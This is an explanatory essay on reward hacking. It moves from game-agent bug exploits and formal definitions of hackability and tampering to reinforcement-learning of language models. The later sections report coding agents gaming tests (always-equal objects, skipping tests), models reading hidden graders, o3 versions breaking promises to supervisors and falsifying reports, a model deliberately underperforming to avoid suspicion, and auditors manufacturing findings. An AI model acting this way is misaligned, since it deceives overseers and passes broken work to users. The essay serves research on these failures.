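Let J_impl(π) be the average return of a policy π in the implemented environment, and let J_int(π) be what the same reward rule would pay in the intended one. Suppose one policy uses a bug and another plays as the designers expected. The bug causes trouble when both of these hold:

J_impl(bug) > J_impl(intended play)

J_int(bug) < J_int(intended play)

Only the first inequality affects training. The agent never takes a step in the intended environment, so its experience contains no information about J_int. Hopping around a finished Q\*bert level might earn nothing or lose points in the intended game, and the agent would learn the same behavior either way. Longer training improves the agent's estimate of J_impl, which can make an exploit more reliable, but it gives the agent no reason to stop using it.

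If the reward is computed correctly, the cause of the exploit must be in the game, the simulated physics, the rule itself or a wrapper function other than the reward check.

### How often a bug has to work

Many bugs work only some of the time. Let H be the average return when the bug triggers, L the average return when the attempt fails, and V the return of reliable ordinary play. If the bug triggers with probability p, a policy that tries it earns more on average when

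pH + (1 − p)L > V

As long as H is greater than L, this rearranges to

p > (V − L) / (H − L)

For Q\*bert, the next best run gives V = 16,673, and the earlier estimates were H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100, so the break-even frequency is about 1.5 percent. It would be 1.1 percent with the alternative estimates of H and L, and 1.7 percent if every failed attempt had scored nothing. The glitch worked in 27 percent of the test games. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 14 percent, is about eight times the highest break-even frequency.

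The formula also shows why mild countermeasures would have failed. Sticky actions that spoiled one attempt in four would cut the success rate to 20 percent, still more than ten times the break-even rate. A five-minute time limit would raise the break-even rate to about 8 percent if V and L stayed the same. At a success rate of 27 percent, trying the glitch would lower the agent's expected score only if a successful game earned less than about 57,000 points, the amount earned in roughly a minute and a half of blinking.

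Discounting can matter more. With γ = 0.99, a bug that yields 40 points per step is worth at most 4,000 points, however long it lasts. Discounting also shrinks V and L, but an endless source of points loses much of its advantage over a large immediate gain.

The evolution strategy that found the glitch did not maximize the average score exactly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ranked each variant by its score in a single game, so the value of p above which the update favors the glitch depends on how many successes it takes to carry most of the ranking's weight. Suppose half of the 798 variants try the glitch and the other half play reliably. Successful glitches fill the top places, and the top ten places carry just over half of the total weight. When p is 2.5 percent, ten of the 399 variants that try the glitch succeed on average, so the update favors the glitch when p is higher than that.

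### Optimal policies and trained policies

The break-even frequency shows which policy is better, but training may not find that policy. All six of the Freiburg team's Q\*bert runs used the same game, score and time limit, and only one ended with the glitch. If a single episode triggers a bug by chance with probability q, the probability of at least one trigger in N episodes is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is one in a million and N is 800,000, this is 55 percent. Training then has to reinforce the behavior before it disappears again.

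Training can also settle on a bug that yields less reward than intended play. In Minecraft, one network learned to collect phantom items, even though a phantom crafting table, unlike a real one, does not lead to further rewards. An exploit therefore shows that training found and reinforced a behavior, but not that the behavior was the best available.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat optimization as a search that tends to move toward policies with higher reward, without assuming that it reaches the best one. They ask whether raising the training reward could ever make the agent worse by the standard its designers care about.

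### When two rewards are hackable

Their definition compares two reward functions in one environment. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average returns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

For example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's preference, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not, with nothing in between.

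The second reward also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 to the owner and earns 0.5 from the second reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time is worth 1.4 to the owner but earns only 0.4, so the robot earns more by doing what is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If an agent can vary its policy continuously, two reward functions are safe from reversals only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that the return is a weighted sum:

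J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. If two rewards weight these visits in ways that rank any policies differently, some small change in the visits raises one reward's weighted sum and lowers the other's. An agent that can adjust its policy in every direction can make that change. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

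*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that this standard may be too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but also notes that it is strict. Almost every imperfect reward is hackable by this definition, so calling a reward hackable conveys little in practice.

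### Applying the definition to faulty dynamics

Both reward functions in the definition operate under the same rules for how states change, so the definition fits bug exploits poorly. Suppose the designers of the Q\*bert experiment wanted the agent to score points by playing the game as intended. For that game, they would have written the same reward they used, namely points. Identical reward functions never conflict, so the pair is unhackable, even though the agent spent its time in a level that should have ended.

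One solution is to write a second reward function for the game as it actually runs. This function could give no reward for points scored in the blinking level, and it would then form a hackable pair with the original reward. The same method works for impossible movements, because a reward can depend on the states before and after an action. The second function could give no reward for any change that the intended physics would not have allowed.

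This becomes harder when the benefit of a bug comes later. The Sonic agent that slipped through a wall may have gone on to earn reward by running normally through the rest of the level. A reward function based only on those later steps would not detect the exploit. It would have to subtract the entire benefit at the moment the agent passed through the wall, or keep a record that the agent had done so.

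The other solution is to keep one reward function and compare two environments, as in the inequalities for J_impl and J_int. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for learned simulators. This comparison requires specifying what the intended environment would do in every state that the policies reach. The blinking level has no counterpart in the intended game, so someone would have to decide what should happen there.

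Skalse and colleagues mention the cartwheeling Half Cheetah as an example of how better optimization can suddenly change an agent's behavior. The case fits their definition only with a second reward function, such as one that counts running but not rolling, or one that excludes speed gained from physics engine errors. The right choice depends on what the researchers wanted from the robot.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

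*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward process from gaming the reward. The reward process consists of the reward function, the sensors or code that supply its input, and any means by which people update the function. An agent tampers with this process if it influences it inappropriately. If it leaves the process alone but finds states that the function rewards too highly, it is only gaming the reward.

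Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two types. Reward-function tampering changes the function itself or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes how the information that reaches the function relates to the facts that matter. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. They also call input tampering a variety of gaming, so tampering and gaming overlap.

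The table applies these terms to cases from the earlier sections and to a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, in which a learning agent exploits a real bug in some versions of Super Mario. The bug lets a player run arbitrary code by performing a particular sequence of actions.

| Exploit | Source of the reward | Effect of the behavior | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in CoastRunners | Game score | Repeats ordinary hits | Gaming only |
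| Blinking level in Q\*bert | Game score | Keeps a level from ending | Gaming only |
| Box surfing | Whether a hider is in view | Gives the seeker a real view | Gaming only |
| Hallucination in NetHack | Symbol next to the agent | Makes another monster look like the Oracle | Input tampering |
| R2D3 and the wall sensor | Contact sensor | Leaves the sensor active without contact | Input tampering |
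| Running code in Super Mario | Game score | Could set the score directly | Reward-function tampering |

In each of the best-known glitches, the score or the line-of-sight check kept working as before, so these glitches are not tampering. Most of the faults in reward checks are closer to input tampering, because the agent produced the sign of an event that had not happened.

These classifications depend on where one draws the boundary of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

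a · (number of diamonds) + b · (number of rocks)

The designers want only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b −1. But stepping on certain squares switches these numbers between −1 and 1, and an optimal agent sets both to 1 and collects everything. The rules of movement are the same for these squares as for any other part of the world. Stepping on them counts as tampering only because the designers regard a and b as part of the reward function.

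The same question applies to Q\*bert if ChildOfCv's unconfirmed theory is right and the game overwrites the bonus timer with Coily's position. Someone would call the exploit gaming if they treat the timer as ordinary game state, but could call it tampering if they treat the bonus routine and its timer as part of the reward process.

Skalse and colleagues find the distinction "somewhat imprecise" for a related reason. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking because, if the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalize them all. But Everitt and colleagues point out that once an agent has replaced its reward function, the original function can no longer penalize it.

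The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that evaluate predicted futures with their current reward function, even if the function would change in those futures. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function. But it would still prefer Q\*bert's blinking level, because the current function rewards the points scored there. Everitt and colleagues say their methods do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

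Krakovna and colleagues write that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its task specification, whereas one acting in the real world can. The Super Mario bug may be an exception. If the wrapper reads the reward from the game's memory, and play can rewrite that memory, the agent could change its reward from within the simulator.

### The environment as part of the specification

Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. On this view, a simulator bug is an ordinary specification error, because the designers described the world wrongly. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to "a failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug itself, because the designers made a false assumption about the simulated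 physics.

There is a mathematical reason to treat flaws in the reward rule and flaws in the dynamics together. A policy's return depends on both the rule and the dynamics, and changing either can change which of two policies earns the higher return. Dharna and colleagues note that the CoastRunners boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had had no lagoon. Neither change would have required a different reward rule.

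The same kind of error occurs in physical experiments, where there is no simulator bug to exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to oscillate 25,000 times per second. They provided transistors but no capacitors, which normally set the timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The researchers had assumed that a circuit would have to generate its own signal, and their scoring rule also rewarded amplified noise, so the reward and the surroundings both contributed to the error.

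Krakovna and colleagues extend the point to real-world software. A system that directs traffic might rely on the false assumption that the routing infrastructure has no security vulnerabilities. Its designers may never have stated this assumption or even thought of it.

Separating specification from learning is useful even when specification is defined this broadly, because a better learning algorithm will not correct a false assumption and may find a more intricate way to exploit it. The main objection is that the definition covers almost everything except poor learning, so an engineer can't use it to identify what to repair.

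### A separate fault in the environment

Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints because the two need different fixes. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing what earns reward, and they fix an environment by removing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* similarly separates "misspecified fitness functions", meaning badly chosen scoring rules, from "unintended debugging".

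The best argument for separating reward errors from bugs in the environment is that a reward can be right even when the environment is faulty. Rewarding a robot for forward distance may be sensible on real ground, and a jump caused by a simulated contact error is not evidence against that reward. Changing the reward to suit the simulator could even make it worse. For instance, a penalty for high speed might stop a Half Cheetah from cartwheeling, but it would also punish fast running.

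The weakness of this division is that a behavior's label can depend on how it was fixed, as with the StarCraft II escape. Dharna and colleagues classified the hiders' endless running as an environment problem because OpenAI changed both the reward and the arena to stop it.

The inequalities for J_impl and J_int provide a test that does not depend on the repair. The test is whether, under the same reward rule, the unwanted policy would still earn more than intended play in the intended environment. If so, the reward is at fault; otherwise, the environment is. In the intended version of Q\*bert, the level would end and the exploit would earn little, so the environment is at fault. In CoastRunners, circling would still earn the boat more than intended play, so the reward is at fault.

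A Pokémon Red agent shows how this test differs from classifying a fault by its fix. Its developer, Whidden, rewarded it for seeing screens unlike those it had seen before, hoping that it would explore. Instead it stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference between screens, but removing the animations would also have worked. By this test the fault was in the reward, because the animations are part of the intended game and the agent would still have earned reward there by watching them.

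The test fails when the designers have not decided what the intended environment contains. For example, OpenAI's researchers may never have considered where the hide-and-seek arena should end. The hiders' endless running was a fault in the environment if the intended arena had walls, but otherwise they would have earned the same reward in the intended game, and the fault was in the reward.

### Speedrunners and benchmark scores

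Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, often use glitches, and many of their communities rank runs with glitches separately from runs without them. The Q\*bert agent's play would be acceptable under rules that allow glitches, because it got more points by playing the game on the cartridge with only the joystick.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the result in much this way, listing the discovery of "novel solutions that exploit the game design" and of bugs among their contributions, along with the high scores. Krakovna and colleagues agree that an agent's use of a loophole is unimportant when comparing learning algorithms, and they call such behavior a good sign. The algorithm is meant to maximize the objective it is given, and it has done so in an unexpected way.

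It is also hard to say which surprising solutions are illegitimate. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum, from AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts did not expect but came to admire, to an agent that turned a red Lego block over instead of stacking it on a blue one, because its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. They write that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Appealing to the designers' intentions often doesn't settle the question, because those can be hard to determine too, especially for a game that is decades old.

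The analogy with speedrunning is limited because speedrunners choose a category and know its rules, so people who read the rankings know what a record means. A table of Atari scores usually has no such categories. Someone who sees the glitch run's average beside an ordinary run's may conclude that the first agent plays better, although it probably scored less in most of its games. The score is a fair measure of how many points the method can collect, but it doesn't reliably show how well the method plays Q\*bert.

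The defense also depends on performance in the simulated world being what matters. That can be true for a game, where the cartridge's behavior can be the final standard, but it isn't true for a robot that has to work in the real world.

### The search process and the agent's aims

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's network rather than expressing how good an outcome is. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the parts of the network that recognize trash, seek it and put it away. Turner also argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, although people often describe exploits as if the agent wanted reward and looked for a way to get it.

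The Q\*bert agent fits this description well. Training used the score only to select parameters. The parameters were fixed during a test game, and the network would have chosen the same actions without the reward. The search kept parameters that led to high scores, which is enough to explain the hopping without assuming that the network represented the score or aimed to raise it.

Turner's second claim also fits, because the ranking gave a million points no more weight than any other first place.

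The PETS agents that learned to cartwheel are different because their planner compared predicted rewards before each action, so reward affected their decisions during play as well as training. But the comparison was of predicted speed and effort, and nothing suggests that the agents valued the reward number separately from the movements it measured.

Training could produce agents that pursue reward. An agent that predicts what will earn reward and acts on that prediction could adapt to a new task faster than one with fixed habits. Training on many tasks might favor such an agent if it can learn how each task is scored. This is a serious possibility for some systems, but the Q\*bert result is not evidence for it, because a network trained on one game does not need to adapt to new tasks.

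### Where the readings disagree

Krakovna and colleagues disagree with Dharna and colleagues mostly about wording. Both groups accept that the designers made a mistake, that training responded to the environment as implemented, and that researchers can repair the environment. They differ on what "specification" includes. The underlying factual question is whether the same reward would produce good behavior in a corrected environment, and researchers can answer it case by case under either definition.

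Calling an exploit legitimate involves a judgment about the experiment's purpose. Two people can agree on the facts of the Q\*bert glitch and still disagree about whether it is legitimate, because one wants to test a search algorithm and the other wants to train a competent player. The disagreement becomes factual when someone uses the score to predict something else, such as performance on a later level or on a real robot.

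Whether an agent pursues reward is a factual question about the agent that can't be settled by the other readings. An environment can be badly specified whether the agent has habits, plans or a desire for points. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from using words differently. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. By that definition, the Q\*bert agent had an instrumental goal to keep the level from ending, even if its network represented no goals.

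Dharna and colleagues write that agents treat every quirk of their world "as a legitimate resource to exploit", and that a system able to reach its goal by leaving the intended sandbox will do so. This is roughly right about which behavior training reinforces, but too strong as a prediction about a particular agent, since most of the Q\*bert runs never used a glitch that would have multiplied their scores.

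### After a patch

According to the formal argument, training in a patched environment should favor the highest-reward behavior that the search can still find. If the search can still find another bug that increases the reward, the agent may learn to exploit that one next. For example, after OpenAI enclosed the hide-and-seek arena, hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls. If no such bug remains, the original reward may be enough to produce the intended behavior. Sims's creatures evolved ordinary movement once he had fixed two errors, and the NERO robots learned to walk around walls once they could no longer climb them.

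These outcomes do not favor either Krakovna and colleagues' reading or Dharna and colleagues'. Both are compatible with the bug being the only mistake or one of several. But they direct attention to different repairs. A designer who thinks of the reward and the environment as one specification may add a penalty for the exploit, which can have to be very large. For a method that maximizes average score, the penalty would have to be about 924,000 points for each successful Q\*bert glitch to make the glitch no better than ordinary play. If the program that detects the glitch caught only half of the successes, the penalty would have to be about 1.85 million. Fixing the environment so that the level ends removes the incentive without a detector.

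Someone who considers the glitch a legitimate solution would treat the patched version as a new game with its own record. If finding the glitch was a sign of a stronger algorithm, that algorithm should still do well compared with other algorithms after the patch. The existing runs are inconclusive, because of the two canonical runs without the glitch, one beat all three runs of OpenAI's method and the other did not. Nobody has reported repeating the experiment on a patched game.

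On Turner's reading, a policy shaped by past reward should, without retraining, keep producing its old behavior even when that behavior no longer earns reward. The Q\*bert network would presumably finish the first level, make its usual jumps and continue into the second level with habits that no longer earned extra points. A policy that pursued reward and could detect that the bonus had stopped should change its behavior without any update to its parameters.

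The Q\*bert network is a poor subject for this test, because it receives no reward as input and has at most the score on the screen to go by. It could fail to adapt simply because it lacks the information or the ability. A PETS agent would choose new actions at once if researchers changed the reward formula in its planner. If they repaired the physics instead, its networks would at first keep predicting the old results, and the agent might keep trying to cartwheel until new experience corrected them. A more informative test would use an agent that can learn how its behavior is scored and can act on that knowledge. Researchers can run such tests on language models.

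## Whether the lesson carries over to language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers train the leading ones further with reinforcement learning. In this training, the policy gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, an episode is one answer or one attempt at a task, and the reward usually comes at the end. Dharna and colleagues argue that these models still have the failures of game-playing agents and that their broader abilities can make those failures worse. How well the comparison holds depends partly on whether the reward comes from another neural network or from an ordinary program.

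### Rewards predicted by a network

Language models have no built-in score, like a game's, for how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, called a learned reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's output then serves as the reward for training the language model.

Q\*bert kept counting points correctly in the blinking level. A reward model only predicts scores, and its predictions can be wrong for text unlike the examples that people judged. Training moves the policy toward text with the highest predicted score, and some of that text scores well only because the prediction is wrong. The Doom agent that made fireballs disappear benefited from a similar error, but in a learned simulator rather than a learned reward.

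Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgments, optimized policies against those, and scored the results with the original model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes the finding that this true score at first rose in proportion to √K and later fell, where K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For example, a policy that gives only the best one percent of the answers it would originally have given has a K of log 100, or about 4.6.

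The true score falls only if prediction errors become larger or more extreme among the answers with the highest predicted scores. If true quality and prediction error followed independent bell curves, choosing answers by predicted score would still raise the true score, though by less than choosing by true quality.

Aouad and colleagues then asked how much improvement a given number of human comparisons, M, can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true score is at most

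σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.6σ, and moving the policy beyond K = 6.4 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 17 percent.

The formula's general shape fitted the experiments closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation. But the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one, so they did not test reinforcement learning directly. The formula also gives an upper limit, which doesn't by itself predict a fall.

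Developers can collect new judgments and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the problem but helps less each time. A bug in a game is easier to deal with, since a programmer who makes Q\*bert's first level end properly removes that glitch for good.

### Rewards computed by a program

For programming tasks, developers can use a reward much more like a game score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem to fix, and earns the reward if its changes pass a hidden set of tests.

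Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the only test checks that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A function that returns [1, 2, 3] for every input passes. If the written rule is "pass the test", the reward follows the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't capture the task, as in CoastRunners. More tests would catch this function, but one with a longer list of memorized answers could pass those too.

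The checking code can also have a bug. In many programming languages, a program can define its own rule for when two objects are equal. A function could return an object that counts as equal to everything, and a poorly written test would pass even though the function had not sorted the list. This resembles the faulty checks in Minecraft and NetHack, where the agent passed the check without completing the task. A model with access to the test files could go further and mark the difficult tests to be skipped, which would be tampering with the reward process.

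### Passing tests without solving the task

*SpecBench* (2026) measured how far test results can diverge from how well software works. Coding agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

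All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones. This gap grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, and it was larger for smaller models.

Some of this gap may not be reward hacking. Two features can work separately but fail together because of an honest mistake, which is more likely in larger programs. *SpecBench* assumes that an agent that followed the specification could pass both sets of tests, but an agent that tried to follow it and lacked the skill might not. Whatever its cause, the gap shows that passing the visible tests is poor evidence that software works. Researchers would have to inspect the code to learn how much of the gap came from deliberate shortcuts.

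*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on problems with clear instructions. That finding excludes solutions that relied on rough heuristics. Hacking was far more common on ambiguous problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as the models became more capable.

This decline does not extend to every developer. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating that the evaluation group METR had recorded for any public model in one standard test setup. *Coding or Cheating?* also found that models use similar commands but differ in how often they resort to exploits and how far they take them. Some models identified the environment as a benchmark and continued anyway.

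### Finding a fault by reading

The Q\*bert policy found its glitch through blind variation, without any description of the bug, whereas a language model can read the code. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a model could open a game's source file, notice the planted bug and use it in the same trial, with no change to its parameters.

The argument about return explains a bug exploit when training in the faulty environment reinforces it. It explains less when a language model has never trained on the game, because the behavior must then come from something more general, such as a habit of looking for easy ways to succeed or an interpretation of the task that allows using the bug.

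Some models also look for information about how they are scored. GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed details of a hidden set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some versions of OpenAI's o3, saved partway through training, searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to bring out such behavior.

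Researchers can sometimes read the plan too, because many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which the Q\*bert network did not. However, the written reasoning is incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of attempts they took such an action without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

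A model that understands how people check its work can also make an exploit harder to notice. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

These cases raise the question of whether a policy has only learned behavior that earned reward or also acts on beliefs about what will earn it. The Q\*bert network could not help answer it. Højmark and colleagues call acting on such beliefs reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about the grader.

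If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking model will both act honestly, so observing honest behavior does not show which kind a model is. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers. One copy of the model learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favor of the grader.

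The users' preference must oppose the grader's because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also be less reliable, since a model may recognize the test. One model in the study decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The team checked the method on models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, except for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. The original model already leaned toward the grader, so changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

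They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just absorbed the documents better, because better absorption should have widened those gaps too.

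In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

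The late version already broke promises close to 87 percent of the time before it saw the documents, so it did not learn this behavior from them. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate. The result is still worrying because the improvement seems to have depended on what the model thought would score well, and it might disappear if the model later concluded that nobody was grading honesty.

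The increase was less clear on two of the four main coding tests. All four versions came from a single training run, and none was the finished product that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with program-computed rewards. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this does not contradict the o3 result, but it shows that such training does not always produce a measurable increase.

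Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat on tests during training. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit tests can therefore accompany a wider sensitivity to graders, though the degree varies greatly between models.

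### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

A policy trained on one game can succeed with habits that fit only that game. The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in many environments. Apollo Research's later paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning.

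A small calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose training consists of T attempts, divided equally among N environments, and a fraction s of what a model learns in one environment carries over to each of the others. A strategy then gets the equivalent of

(T / N) · (1 + s · (N − 1))

attempts' worth of practice in each environment. With 1,000 attempts in a single environment, every strategy gets 1,000. With the same 1,000 attempts spread over 100 environments, a local habit with s = 0.02 gets about 30, while a general strategy with s = 0.3 gets about 307. Hide-and-seek had a milder version of this, since varied layouts discouraged strategies that worked in only one of them.

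*Physics of RL* explored the idea in a toy model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety this took. The model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither assumption is certain. One reader of the post suggested that context-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore mostly favor general competence.

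The o3 experiment followed one run over time without changing the variety of its tasks, so it does not test this hypothesis. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on either few or many kinds of task, using equal computation, and then measure reward-seeking in each.

A trait can also spread during training without increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its chance of reward. Some actions also have a trait that is more common among good actions but does not affect the reward. Suppose 60 percent of good actions and 40 percent of bad ones have the trait. If a policy starts by choosing good and bad actions equally often and ends by choosing only good ones, the share of its actions with the trait rises from 50 to 60 percent.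 Thinking about graders might have spread this way during o3's training, for instance by accompanying careful reasoning that earned the reward.

### Where the analogy is weakest

The Q\*bert network began with no knowledge of what a level was or why a player would want to finish one. A language model is first trained on a huge amount of human writing, in which a request to fix a program normally means making it work. This may give it a strong tendency toward the intended behavior before it receives any reward. There is a small precedent in Minecraft, where the network with more practice in ordinary crafting did not come to rely on phantom items. But human writing also describes glitches, cheating in exams and ways to please an examiner, which makes some exploits easier for the model to find.

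Language models also receive instructions that state at least part of what the designers want, whereas the Q\*bert agent was never told to finish the level. The higher rate of hacking on ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* suggests that clear instructions help, though ambiguous problems may also have been harder to solve without hacking. Instructions were not enough for the late version of o3, which broke promises it had just made. If breaking an instruction makes success more likely and doesn't change the reward for success, training favors breaking it.

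Language model developers can, however, reward behavior that an Atari score does not measure. OpenAI reported in 2026 that when it added a small share of examples rewarding beneficial traits to mostly standard reinforcement learning, the model's behavior improved beyond those examples. A game agent trained only on a score has no comparable general standard of conduct to learn.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the reward instead. They trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or by a yes-or-no reward for models with a planted behavior. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

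Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method was harder to exploit. The best auditor, which started from Claude Haiku 4.5, came to rely on controlled experiments. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. To keep false accusations rare, the researchers also had to include models with nothing to find.
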